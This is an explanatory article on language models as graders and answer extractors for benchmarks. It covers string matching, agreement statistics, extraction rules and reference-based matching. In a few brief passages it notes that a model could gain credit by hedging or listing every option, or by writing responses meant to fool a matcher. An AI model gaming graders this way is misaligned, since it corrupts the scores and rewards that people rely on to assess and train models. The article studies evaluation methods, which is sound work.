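# Language models as graders and answer extractors

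## What a grader does and whom it replaces

A grader, also called an "LLM judge" or "autograder", is a language model that reads another system's output and returns a verdict or a score. Benchmark builders use graders to decide whether an answer to an exam question is right, and developers use them to compare chatbots or to produce a training signal for the next model. The appeal is mostly cost. Once language models began to answer in paragraphs, someone had to read the answers, and hiring people to do it is slow and expensive.

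### From matching strings to model graders

Before that, a few lines of code did most of the grading. *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension benchmark of more than 100,000 questions, used two measures that later work copied. Exact match counts a prediction as correct only if it is identical to one of the stored answers, ignoring punctuation and articles. The F1 score gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of the fraction of the prediction's words that appear in the stored answer and the fraction of the stored answer's words that appear in the prediction. If the stored answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the prediction is "monsoon trough", exact match gives 0 and F1 gives about 0.67. Human answers, scored against other people's answers to the same questions, reached 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. The mismatches came mostly from inessential words that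 some people included and others left out.

String matchers can reject a correct answer because it is worded differently from the stored one. This became a much bigger problem when systems started writing sentences instead of copying short phrases out of a passage. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) gives a typical example in which the string matcher rejected a model's full-sentence answer because it gave the date as "September 8, 2010" and the stored answer was "8 September 2010".

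In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) compared exact match with human marking on 301 factual questions. With no examples in its prompt, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% when the researchers marked the same answers by hand. The ranking of systems also changed. With 64 example questions in its prompt, InstructGPT ranked first under human marking but below nearly every other system by exact match.

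Kamalloo and colleagues also tried using a language model as the grader. One prompt gave the question of what Beijing was previously known as, the stored answer "Peking" and the candidate "Jicheng", and asked whether the candidate was correct. It was, because both are old names for the city, but comparing the two strings can't show that. When InstructGPT graded its own answers, it put their accuracy at 77.1%, which was too high but far closer to the human figure than exact match was. People had rejected 47 answers that contained unsupported claims. InstructGPT accepted 30 of these, and GPT-4 accepted 9. The researchers concluded that nothing could yet replace human evaluation.

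A month later, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported a much more optimistic result on a different task: judging which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, on open-ended questions with no stored answer. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues collected answers from six chatbots to the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a benchmark they had written for the purpose, and had both GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, vote on pairs of answers. Where both sides expressed a clear preference, GPT-4 agreed with the human vote 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. The often-repeated claim that strong graders agree with people "over 80%" of the time comes from this paper.

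The figure is based on only 859 of 1,343 comparisons. The rest involved ties, or cases in which GPT-4 changed its pick when the two answers swapped places. With those included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% between people, where random voting would give 33%. Still, a model that agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other was good enough for most users, and *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes model grading as the dominant way to evaluate language models.

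### The grading function

Grading can be written as a function:

$$g(x, y, r, R) = v$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the response, $r$ a reference answer, $R$ a rubric and $v$ the verdict. The reference answer is whatever the benchmark's authors treat as correct. The rubric is a written list of criteria, for cases where no single answer is right. Both are optional, and *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) lists them, together with a few already-graded examples, as things one can add to the prompt to make judgements more reliable. A grader that returns "correct" or "incorrect" against a reference answer is a verifier. (Some verifiers are just sets of rules, with no language model in them.)

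Giving a grader a reference answer can greatly reduce its errors. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, each pair in both orders, for a total of 20 judgements. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of them. They then had GPT-4 solve each problem without seeing the candidate answers, and put its solution into the grading prompt as the reference. The failures fell to 3. GPT-4 could often solve the problems itself, but the wrong answers in the prompt misled it. With a reference, it only had to compare the candidate answers with a solution it already had.

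*Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on search and recommendation, treats the grader $g$ as a measuring instrument made up of the model and its version, the prompt, the rubric, the scale, the decoding settings (how the model picks its words) and the threshold at which a score counts as a pass. On this view, a test of the grader is a test of that whole combination, so rewriting the prompt after validation produces a new grader that has not been validated.

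### A person, a key or an oracle

Whether a verdict is any good depends on whose verdict it is supposed to reproduce.

Often the model replaces a human rater and is judged against the ratings people would have given. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), 54 models and three human annotators per item scored answers against a reference as 0, 0.5 or 1. A model passed if its pattern of agreement with the annotators resembled that of another human annotator.

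Sometimes the model checks responses against an answer key. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions with stored answers, used OpenAI's o3-mini to decide whether each response matched. The key still determines what counts as right, but the model can accept the same answer written differently, such as a fraction in place of a decimal.

An oracle is a judge that is always right. Nobody has one, so researchers use the word for the best available substitute. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) writes $\text{Oracle}(P,R)$ for the label that an expensive source, such as a human expert, would give to a response $R$ to a prompt $P$, and $J(P,R)$ for the cheap label from a model. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) collects a small "oracle" sample of costly labels and uses it to calibrate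 cheap scores on everything else. For a forecast, the substitute is what later happened.

These substitutes also have errors, sometimes many. *Humanity's Last Exam* estimated, after two rounds of auditing, that experts disagree on 15.4% of its public questions. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), experts repaired faulty questions and answers in that benchmark, and seven models then scored roughly 8 to 12 percentage points higher overall and 30 to 40 points higher on the repaired items. GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52% on those items. The repairs changed some questions as well as some answers, so bad keys may not explain the whole gain. But a grader that followed the original key perfectly would have marked many good answers wrong, and comparing its marks with that key would have shown no mistakes.

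Adding more graders doesn't solve this problem. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* that graders with the same bias can agree with each other and all be wrong.

### One response or two

The function above takes one response and returns a verdict on it, which researchers call single-response or pointwise grading. In pairwise grading the function takes two responses to the same question and returns the better one, or a tie:

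$$g_{\text{pair}}(x, y_a, y_b) \in \{a, b, \text{tie}\}$$

Zheng and colleagues note that pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Six chatbots make 15 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. Single-response grading scales better, but it can miss small differences, and its scores may shift when the grading model changes. In their data, GPT-4's pairwise picks matched the picks implied by its single scores in 97% of cases without ties, but in only 70% with ties included.

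A pairwise verdict ranks two answers against each other, so one wins even if both are wrong. That is fine for collecting preference data, the labelled pairs from which developers train reward models, but a student can't use it to find out whether a proof holds. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) makes roughly the same distinction. It associates pairwise comparison with preferences, and pointwise scoring with rubric-based marking and educational feedback, where the absolute level matters.

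Rubrics come from education too. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, sort them by how finely they divide the judgement. A holistic rubric yields one overall score. An analytic rubric yields a separate score for each dimension, say accuracy and clarity. An atomic rubric breaks the judgement into yes-or-no questions, so that the grader never has to decide how good something is, only whether it is there. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives the usual way of adding up such answers:

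$$s(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, v(x, y, c_k)$$

Each $c_k$ is a criterion, $v$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not, and the weights $w_k$ are non-negative and sum to 1. Suppose a rubric for a medical answer gives 0.5 for naming the likely cause, 0.3 for saying when to see a doctor and 0.2 for plain language. A response that names the cause in plain language but doesn't say when to see a doctor scores 0.7. Whether that score is fair depends on the weights, which somebody had to choose.

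### Two kinds of error, and agreement beyond chance

A verifier can fail by marking a wrong answer correct, which is a false positive, or by marking a correct answer wrong, which is a false negative. String matching errs almost entirely on the side of false negatives. The 30 unsupported answers that InstructGPT let through were false positives. (Some papers turn the terms around. For Shen and colleagues a "positive" is a response that fails, so their true-positive rate is the share of failures that the grader catches.)

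Counting wrong rejections and wrong acceptances separately is useful because they offset each other in the overall accuracy. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct, and a grader wrongly rejects 6 of those and wrongly accepts 8 of the other 40. The measured accuracy is 62%, close to the true 60%, even though 14 of the 100 verdicts are wrong.

Counting false positives requires knowing the truth. Often there are only two judges, perhaps a model and a person, and the most one can measure is how far they agree. Suppose they mark the same 100 answers like this:

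| | Person: correct | Person: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Model: correct | 85 | 5 |
| Model: incorrect | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 of 100. But each of them marks 90% of the answers correct, and two judges who did that at random would agree most of the time anyway. Both would mark an answer correct with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both would mark it incorrect with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance alone gives 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa takes this out:

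$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

The observed agreement is $p_o$ and the chance agreement is $p_e$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. On a common scale that Han and colleagues use, 0.44 counts as "moderate". Their human annotators had an average kappa of 0.80 with each other. The table shows where the model and the person disagreed. The model marked ten answers incorrect, and the person agreed about only five of them.

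Kappa is known to depend on the mix of labels. If the judges had agreed on 45 correct and 45 incorrect answers and disagreed on the same ten, raw agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports other coefficients instead of kappa because its validation sets consist mostly of one label. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* includes a version that defines chance agreement as if each judge tossed a fair coin, which also gives 0.80 for the table above. It seems best to print the table next to whichever coefficient is reported.

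The gap between raw agreement and kappa is not confined to toy examples: Norman and colleagues calculate that a grader with "85% agreement" on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48. (Chance probably doesn't explain all of that drop. On an evenly balanced two-way choice, 85% agreement would give 0.70, and the 85% leaves out items that people called ties.)

### One response from start to finish

The grading prompt of *Humanity's Last Exam* includes a worked case that shows the steps. The stored answer is

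$$\frac{\cos(\pi/n)}{2\,(1+\cos(\pi/n))}$$

and the response under test arrives at

$$\frac{\cot(\pi/n)}{2\cot(\pi/2n)}$$

The grader first has to extract the final formula from the response, or write "None" if the response never commits to an answer. When responses keep to a fixed format, a regular expression (a search pattern for text) can do this without a model. If the extractor picks up an intermediate formula by mistake, even a perfect comparison afterwards will use the wrong formula.

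The grader then compares the two formulas. They look quite different, and a string matcher would return a false negative. But $\cot(\pi/n)$ equals $\cos(\pi/n)/\sin(\pi/n)$, and $\cot(\pi/2n)$ equals $(1+\cos(\pi/n))/\sin(\pi/n)$. Dividing one by the other cancels the sines and leaves the stored answer. The grader needs some trigonometry to recognize that the formulas match. The prompt also tells it not to solve the original problem or argue for any answer other than the stored one, so it has the delicate task of using trigonometry to compare the answers without judging whether the stored one is correct.

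The verdict comes last, and here it is "yes". *Humanity's Last Exam* gets the extracted answer, the reasoning and the verdict as separate fields from a single call to the grader. *HLE-Verified* uses one prompt for extraction and another for comparison, and allows "Uncertain" as a verdict. Either way, the "yes" adds one to a benchmark score, or becomes a reward if the response came from a model in training. Somebody still has to mark a sample of the responses by hand to find out how often such a "yes" is wrong.

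## Extracting the final answer from free text

A model that reasons at length can mention thirty numbers before it settles on one. Answer extraction is the task of finding that one. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *ISOSCI*, write it as a function:

$$\text{extract}: \mathcal{Y}^* \to \mathcal{Y} \cup \{\bot\}$$

The input is a response. The output is either an admissible answer or $\bot$, which means that there was no answer to find.

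### A ladder of rules

The usual tool is the regular expression. MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question, has one that Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, reproduce:

`answer is \(?([A-J])\)?`

The pattern looks for the words "answer is", skips an opening bracket if there is one, and keeps the next character if it is a capital letter from A to J. It extracts C from both "the answer is C" and "the answer is (C)", but nothing from "I'd go with C". If a model writes out the option instead of its letter, as in "the answer is Helium", the pattern extracts H.

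Any single pattern misses a lot of phrasings, so developers stack several and try the most trustworthy first. The ladder that Abdaljalil and colleagues use on science problems looks for these, in order:

1. the text after a bold "Final Answer:" tag, which the prompt asks for;
2. the contents of `\boxed{...}`, a typesetting command for putting a frame around a result;
3. a number in an equation set on its own line;
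4. the text after "Therefore" or "The answer is";
5. a number from the last line that contains one;
6. the last line that isn't empty.

The first rule to match ends the search. On multiple-choice questions, a further pass turns an option's text back into its letter.

One of their problems asks for the pressure, in atmospheres, of 2.0 mol of ideal gas that fills 49.2 litres at 300 K. The answer is about 1.0. Suppose a model writes:

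> From PV = nRT, the pressure comes to 1.0 atm.
>
> This holds as long as the gas stays at 300 K.

The response matches none of the first four rules. The fifth starts from the bottom, finds a number in the last line and returns 300. The benchmark allows numerical answers to be off by 2%, but 300 is outside that range, so a correct response scores zero.

The upper rules can also cause errors, because the search stops at the first rule that matches. Suppose the model had written "Therefore nRT = 49.26" on one line and "Dividing by the volume gives 1.0 atm" on the next. Rule 4 would match first and return the intermediate product, 49.26, even though rule 5 would have found the 1.0.

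The ladder also effectively returns $\bot$ only for an empty response. If a model writes "This can't be solved", that sentence is treated as its answer. This is harmless here, since no reference answer will match it, but in a multiple-choice test the same design gives the model a guess it didn't make. When its first patterns fail, the MMLU-Pro code takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J, and failing that, a random option. The pronoun "I" matches, so a model that finishes with "I cannot determine this" is recorded as choosing option I, which will be correct about one time in ten.

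*SEPAL* (2026), which describes a method for combining several models, has a more careful extractor. It first strips out the model's hidden reasoning, then takes the last match within the best group of patterns, and returns "invalid" if nothing matches. The test suite includes responses that use "yes" or "no" in passing, to check that the extractor doesn't mistake those words for answers. During development, the researchers found that one rule was too narrow to catch answers like "A: Yes", so they fixed it and re-scored every saved response the fix affected. Every results file also records which version of the extractor produced it, which is sensible because a small change to a pattern can change a benchmark score.

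### Training a model to extract

The alternative is to have a language model read the response and extract the answer. For *xFinder*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained small models to do only this, which required them to define exactly what a final answer is.

Their definition starts from the key answer sentence, a stretch of the response that contains the final answer. If the question is how old Mark will be in ten years, this sentence can take three forms: the bare answer ("25"), the answer in a stock phrase ("The final answer is 25"), or the question turned into a statement ("Mark will be 25 years old in 10 years"). When several stretches qualify, the one that follows the step-by-step reasoning counts. A response with several qualifying stretches and no such reasoning has no key answer sentence. The extractor returns the allowed option that best matches the sentence, or "[No valid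 answer]" if there is no such sentence.

Yu and colleagues built a dataset to teach this definition, with 26,900 training samples from ten models on eight tasks. GPT-4 labelled each training response twice, using two different prompts. People relabelled the responses whose two labels differed, and all responses to maths questions. Two people labelled each item in the two test sets, which contain 4,961 and 4,482 samples.

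These annotators follow guidelines for cases that a definition leaves open. A response has no valid answer if it names a letter and an option text that don't match. It also has none if it says "The answer is River" when the options are "Nature" and "Technology", even though most readers would guess which one the model meant. If a response gives one result, rejects it after further calculation and gives another, the second one counts.

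The trained extractor takes the question, the response, the answer type and the range of allowed answers as input. It isn't given the correct answer, so that answer can't bias what it extracts.

On the harder test set, where all of the tasks and four of the eight models were absent from the training data, the smallest xFinder model (0.5 billion parameters) extracted the right answer 93.42% of the time. The best rule-based framework, OpenCompass, managed 74.38%. Those two figures cover different questions, because OpenCompass had rules only for lettered options and maths. On these two types the results were:

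| Extractor | Lettered options | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCompass rules | 77.5% | 68.1% |
| LM Eval Harness rules | 65.9% | 20.9% |
| UltraEval rules | 59.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt | 65.8% | 67.0% |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 94.8% | 92.3% |

GPT-4 did worse than xFinder, a model that must be a tiny fraction of its size. This may be partly because xFinder had learned the annotators' conventions from thousands of examples while GPT-4 had only a prompt, but the result still shows that a strong model isn't automatically a good extractor.

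OpenCompass got 88.7% of its verdicts right but only 74.4% of its extractions, because a wrong extraction can still produce a correct verdict. Yu and colleagues give an example. The question was which pair of animals doesn't reproduce the same way, and the correct option was C. The model under test ruled out A and chose D. OpenCompass extracted A and marked the response wrong because A isn't C. The verdict was correct because D was also wrong. This happens often only if the tested model is often wrong. If a model gets 95% of the questions right, nearly every bad extraction will cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

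Yu and colleagues scored Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using extraction rules copied from three evaluation frameworks and keeping the other settings the same. The model scored 80.3% with the rules from LM Eval Harness, 77.0% with those from OpenCompass and 2.2% with those from UltraEval. With xFinder it scored 80.2%, so on this benchmark the LM Eval Harness rules worked well and the UltraEval rules were useless. Someone who saw only the 2.2% could not tell whether the rules were at fault.

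### How often the rules fail now

The models that Yu and colleagues tested date from 2023 and early 2024 and had at most about 14 billion parameters. Newer models follow formatting instructions much better. Nowak and colleagues told 13 open models to finish with "the answer is" and the full text of an option, then counted how often each of their four extraction rules was used on MMLU-Pro. For ten of the models, the first rule handled more than 95% of the outputs. It handled 92% for gpt-oss-20b, and 84% and 73% for two DeepSeek models. The DeepSeek models often left out the space between words. For the model at 73%, 17% of the outputs required the last rule, which takes the final sentence.

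These are match rates, and a pattern can match the wrong text. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) reports that four extraction rules, tried in order, failed to parse fewer than 0.1% of GSM8K responses. The last rule accepts the last standalone number, and a response to a maths problem nearly always has one, so the low failure rate doesn't show that the rules extracted each response's final answer.

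A better test compares the rules with an independent reading of the same responses. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) did this in *BERT-as-a-Judge* for 36 open models on 15 tasks. They asked each model to end with "Final answer:" and its answer, scored the responses with regular expressions, and also had a larger model label them. People agreed with the larger model on 97.5% of a sample of about 3,200 labels. On multiple-choice questions, most of the mid-sized and large models almost never broke the format. On open maths problems, Llama-3 70B broke it more than 60% of the time and Qwen-3 32B about 20%.

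Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also split each model's lost points into those lost in parsing and those lost afterwards. Llama-3 70B lost 30.4 points on maths, 29.0 of them in parsing, and fell 13 places in the ranking. Gemma-3 27B followed the format almost perfectly on reading-comprehension tasks but still lost 28.7 points, because its answers contained more words than the matcher could handle. A better extractor might trim some of the extra words, but the problem is mainly in how the answers are compared.

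The same study also tested using the rules first and calling a small trained grader only when they found no answer. On multiple-choice questions, this raised the share of correct verdicts from 88.8% to 90.5%, compared with 97.7% when the grader handled every response. Most of the errors, then, were in responses from which the rules had extracted an answer. This may be why *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) relied on a language model for its scores even though it asked for a fixed closing phrase to make parsing easy.

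### Whether the wrong format makes an answer wrong

Yu and colleagues think a model shouldn't lose credit for breaking a formatting rule, since the benchmarks they consider are meant to measure knowledge and reasoning. Other developers are stricter. *PetriBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about systems that change state, counts a response with no readable answer as incorrect and keeps it in the total.

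Whether to count an answer that can't be extracted as wrong depends on what the score is for. If a program will read the model's output, it is fair to count an answer the program can't find as a failure, because that answer is useless. If the score is meant to measure the model's ability at maths, a 29-point loss over a missing phrase is a measurement error. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports a strict score as the official result and a lenient score only to explain the failures. Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model, often failed to produce an answer that could be extracted under the strict rules. Without the lenient score, this would have looked like bad reasoning.

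The effect of lenient answer extraction on scores varies a lot between benchmarks. *ArgGYM* (2026), which tests reasoning about arguments, sorted 11,671 failed answers by cause and found only six with the right content in the wrong layout, so leniency would barely change its scores.

*AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, is at the other extreme. Its exact-match scoring had rejected "the entire limb" because the answer key had "entire_limb", and "2-6" because the model typed a longer dash. The developers turned nine items into choices from a fixed list. Failures that they had classed as reasoning failures, counted per model per item, fell from 168 to 77, and the nine converted items account for the whole drop. On one of them, the share of models that succeeded rose from 0% to 96%. But a list also lets a model guess, and it can help the model recall the answer. The chance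 of guessing right on the converted fields rose from zero to between 1.3% and 25%. The developers say the models may have known the answers all along, or the list may have made the questions easier, and their data fit either explanation.

### Missing, unfinished and multiple answers

Lenient extraction cannot help if the model never reached an answer. Reasoning models write long chains of thought, and benchmark developers cap output length to save money. In *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), which tests whether models stick to ecologically sound choices, tight caps left about 95% of the responses from two reasoning models without a readable choice. The researchers tried reading the choice from the probabilities that the model assigned to each option at the cut-off point, but for some models this gave a usable result as little as 1% of the time. The share of usable responses rose to between 96%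 and 100% when the researchers let the models finish, extracted the choice with a second call restricted to a fixed format, and asked one follow-up question if that failed.

Abdaljalil and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens (word fragments) per response and still lost 23% of their calls, mostly to truncation. How these calls are handled can affect the score more than any other scoring decision. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B scored 37% on their 288 problems, but 54% on the 194 problems where it gave a valid response both with and without reasoning. The number of correct answers barely changed, from about 107 to about 105, so the score rose mostly because dropping the invalid responses removed items that had already scored zero. Abdaljalil and colleagues take the rise as confirmation that the invalid responses fell on harder problems. Those problems may have been harder, but we can't tell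 that from responses that break off. If all 88 of the model's invalid responses with reasoning on had been correct, its score would have been about 68%.

Counting unfinished responses as wrong gives a lower bound on accuracy, while dropping them inflates accuracy if the model reaches the length limit mainly on hard questions. It seems best to report both scores, along with the number of unfinished responses.

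Fallback rules make truncation worse because they extract answers from text that wasn't meant to give one. *PetriBench* gives an unfinished response credit if its text contains a correct answer that the parser can read, and for true-or-false questions the fallback takes the last "True" or "False" in the text. A response that breaks off after "we still need to check whether this is True" therefore counts as "True". On a set of questions split evenly between true and false, such responses would be marked correct half the time.

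Several answers in one response need a rule too, and the obvious ones fail in different places. Taking the first match would punish a model that corrects itself. Taking the last match is better for chains of reasoning, but it goes wrong when the model adds a remark after its answer, as in the gas example. And neither rule should reward hedging. One response in the data that Yu and colleagues collected answers a question about where to get a grape by listing all five options after "The answer is". The correct label is "[No valid answer]". A lenient extractor that took whichever option matched the key would have marked it correct, and would do the same for any model that learned to list everything. (Forecasts raise a similar problem when a model gives a range of probabilities instead of one.)

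### When the extractor supplies the answer

A language model used as an extractor can return an answer that the response never gave. Rules can also pick the wrong string, but only from the text of the response. In one problem from the xFinder data, Mike earns 69 dollars, spends 24 on mower blades, and wants to know how many 5-dollar games he can buy with the rest. A response might stop at "Mike has 45 dollars left, and each game costs 5," without giving a final answer. An extractor that can divide is likely to work out that the answer is 9, and if it returns 9, the tested model gets credit for a division it didn't do.

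Some common designs make it easy for the extractor to answer the question itself instead of reporting the response's answer. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) searches for the chosen letter with regular expressions and then with GPT-4o mini, and uses GPT-4o mini's result whenever there is one. GPT-4o mini sees both the question and the response, so it could in principle answer the question itself. Limiting its output to four tokens probably helps by preventing it from writing out any reasoning, but it could still give an answer it has memorized.

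The follow-up question in *Beyond the greenwash* avoids this problem, since the answer comes from the tested model. However, the model might have answered differently without the nudge. The researchers label each item with the method that produced its answer, so anyone can check whether the nudged items look different.

There is some evidence that using a language model when regular expressions find no answer can lower a system's quality. *Noise or Nuance* (2025), a study of using language models to fill in a database of facts, extracted numbers and capitalised names from the responses with regular expressions, then tried adding a language model for the cases where the patterns found nothing. The share of the correct facts that the system recovered rose only from 30% to 31%, while the share of its output that was correct fell from 26.8% to 10.1%. The researchers suspect that the model was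 adding poor answers and not just catching unusual formats. The scores are also consistent with the model faithfully extracting bad answers that the patterns had been discarding by accident.

To separate extraction errors from the tested model's own errors, someone has to compare the extracted answer with the response, regardless of whether the answer is correct. *LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark of formal logic, audited its extractor this way. GPT-4o read 100 responses with their extractions and flagged five as possibly unfaithful. A person then checked those five and ten of the others, and found one clear error and one ambiguous case, hence the reported accuracy of 98–99%. In the clear error, the tested model had changed its answer halfway through and the extractor had kept the old one. The accuracy is encouraging, but nobody checked the other 85 responses by hand, so the figure depends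 on GPT-4o having noticed another language model's mistakes.

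## Comparing an answer with the reference

If the extractor returns "0.5" and the answer key has "1/2", a string comparison marks the answer wrong, but a program that can do arithmetic will mark it correct, as will nearly any language model. All three methods have trouble with answers that are vaguer than the key or correct in a way the key's author didn't foresee.

### Comparing strings and formulas

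The simplest method is exact match. When Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, tried exact match on 141 answers to factual questions, it rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepts any response that contains a stored answer, brought the wrong rejections down to 19 but let 2 wrong answers through. (A response of "1913, not 1912" contains "1912".)

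In maths, a program can do better by comparing what the strings mean. The open-source library Math-Verify does this, according to its description on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. It repairs malformed typesetting commands, removes decoration such as the box around a final answer, and parses the text into an expression for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. It then compares this expression with the reference, starting with quick tests of whether the two texts are the same and whether the expressions have the same structure, as a + b and b + a do. It also compares numbers to a set precision, so that 0.333333 matches 1/3, and can subtract one expression from the other to see whether the difference simplifies to zero.

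The expressions (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 differ in both text and structure, but they match because subtracting one from the other simplifies to zero.

The choice of comparison matters enough that Hugging Face re-scored every model ever submitted to its widely used public leaderboard. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) gives the number as 3,751 and describes the earlier maths scoring as broken. The comparison method can still change without the user noticing. A reward function in the PyTorch documentation, for training models on competition maths, uses symbolic comparison if Math-Verify is installed and plain string comparison otherwise, so the same training code can reward different answers on different machines.

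Symbolic comparison can produce false positives and false negatives. A false negative occurs when the simplifier doesn't find the identity that would reduce the difference between the answer and the reference to zero. The two trigonometric formulas from *Humanity's Last Exam* are a good test for this because they match only after a substitution for each cotangent.

False positives come from tasks that ask for an answer in a particular form. If the question is to factorise x² − 5x + 6, the reference is (x − 2)(x − 3). A model that only copies out x² − 5x + 6 passes under these rules, because the difference between its answer and the reference is zero. The same problem arises with "simplify", "expand" and "write as a single fraction". A language model that reads the question could in principle detect the copying. But if its instructions are to check whether two expressions are equal, accepting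 the copy is correct under those instructions. The safest remedy is probably a separate test of form, such as whether the response is a product of linear factors.

### Giving a model the reference

Most answers outside maths can't be parsed into a form that a program can compare, so a language model has to grade them. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways for a model to do this. A judge without a reference has to decide whether a response is correct, which is often about as hard as answering the question. A matcher sees the reference and only has to decide whether the response is equivalent to it, given the question, which it can do without being able to solve the problem.

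The matching prompt contains the question, the reference and the response, and the model returns a 1 or a 0. A response matches if it carries at least as much information as the reference, in any wording. Numbers must agree to within 1%. The model is told that it need not assess whether the response is correct.

Chandak and colleagues tested this on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, where Math-Verify could supply the right verdicts. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered the questions, and the researchers scored it in several ways. They measured agreement with the right verdicts by Scott's π, a relative of Cohen's kappa:

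| Way of scoring | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice, picking the option the model finds likeliest as a continuation | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Multiple choice, judging each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without the reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters as a matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a matcher | 0.98 |

Without the reference, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, did far worse than a model about 400 times smaller that had it. In ordinary multiple choice, the tested model sees all the options at once and can find the right one by elimination or by spotting the odd one out, and 85% of the errors were false positives. The other two versions of multiple choice prevent this but still did badly. Picking the most likely continuation doesn't let the model reason before it answers, which may be why that version came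 last. Judging each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from matching, but its π was only 0.43 because it was often wrong about which questions the model could answer.

Scott's π has the same form as kappa, but it computes chance agreement as if both judges had the same overall tendency to say "correct". Suppose a grader and a person agree on 80 of 100 answers. If each marks 60 correct, kappa is 0.58. If the grader marks 70 correct and the person 50, so that all 20 disagreements are false positives, kappa rises to 0.60 even though the grader is more biased. Scott's π is 0.58 in both cases, which is why Chandak and colleagues prefer it.

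### How close matchers come to people

A program can check answers to MATH, so grading them doesn't require a language model. For a harder test, Chandak and colleagues chose MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. They removed the multiple-choice options, had four models answer in free text, and used the correct option as the reference.

On MMLU-Pro, a model filtered out questions that make no sense without their options, such as "Which of the following is correct?". The researchers then drew 800 questions, balanced across subjects, and gave 200 to each of the four models. On GPQA-Diamond, all four models answered every question, which made 792 responses. Two authors independently rated how well each response matched the reference on a five-point scale. They used web searches and calculators, and spent about one minute on each MMLU-Pro question and five on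 each GPQA-Diamond question. They also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and whether it had only one right answer. The results include only the questions that both raters passed on both counts, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

On both benchmarks, the two people agreed with each other most, followed closely by the matchers, then by all the judges without a reference, and finally by multiple choice. Among the matchers, Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, had near-human agreement with its reasoning mode switched off, and larger DeepSeek and Llama models fell within the range of disagreement between the two people. When DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini judged without a reference, more than 80% of their errors were false positives.

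This is strong evidence that small models can judge whether a response matches the reference, as the prompt defines a match. The human raters followed nearly the same rules as the prompt, including the 1% tolerance and the requirement that a response cover everything in the reference. They relied on the reference because they mostly lacked the expertise to judge responses without it, so an error in the reference would have misled both them and the models.

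The filter also removed the questions on which matching is hardest. It cut the data by more than half and shifted the rest towards science and engineering, with far fewer questions on law, history and psychology. The study doesn't cover responses written to fool the matcher, for instance by being vague or naming several answers.

Chandak and colleagues found that matching cost no more than multiple choice, even though it needs an extra model call. Models wrote longer responses when the question included options. They tended to solve the problem first, get a result that wasn't among the options, and then start again or go through the options one by one.

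### A check on 95,072 responses

*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) offers a much larger comparison between a model and a set of rules. The benchmark consists of maths problems from the Korean college entrance exam, and GPT-5 decides whether each final answer is equivalent to the reference. Of the 339 problems in the main set, 227 have whole numbers as answers. Once a rule has found the final answer to one of these, checking it takes only a string comparison.

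Park and colleagues had 95,072 responses to these 227 problems. Their rules recovered an answer from 70,431 of them, or 74.1%. The rules and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 99.31% of those answers. Of the 483 disagreements, 351 were answers that GPT-5 accepted and the rules rejected, and 132 were the reverse.

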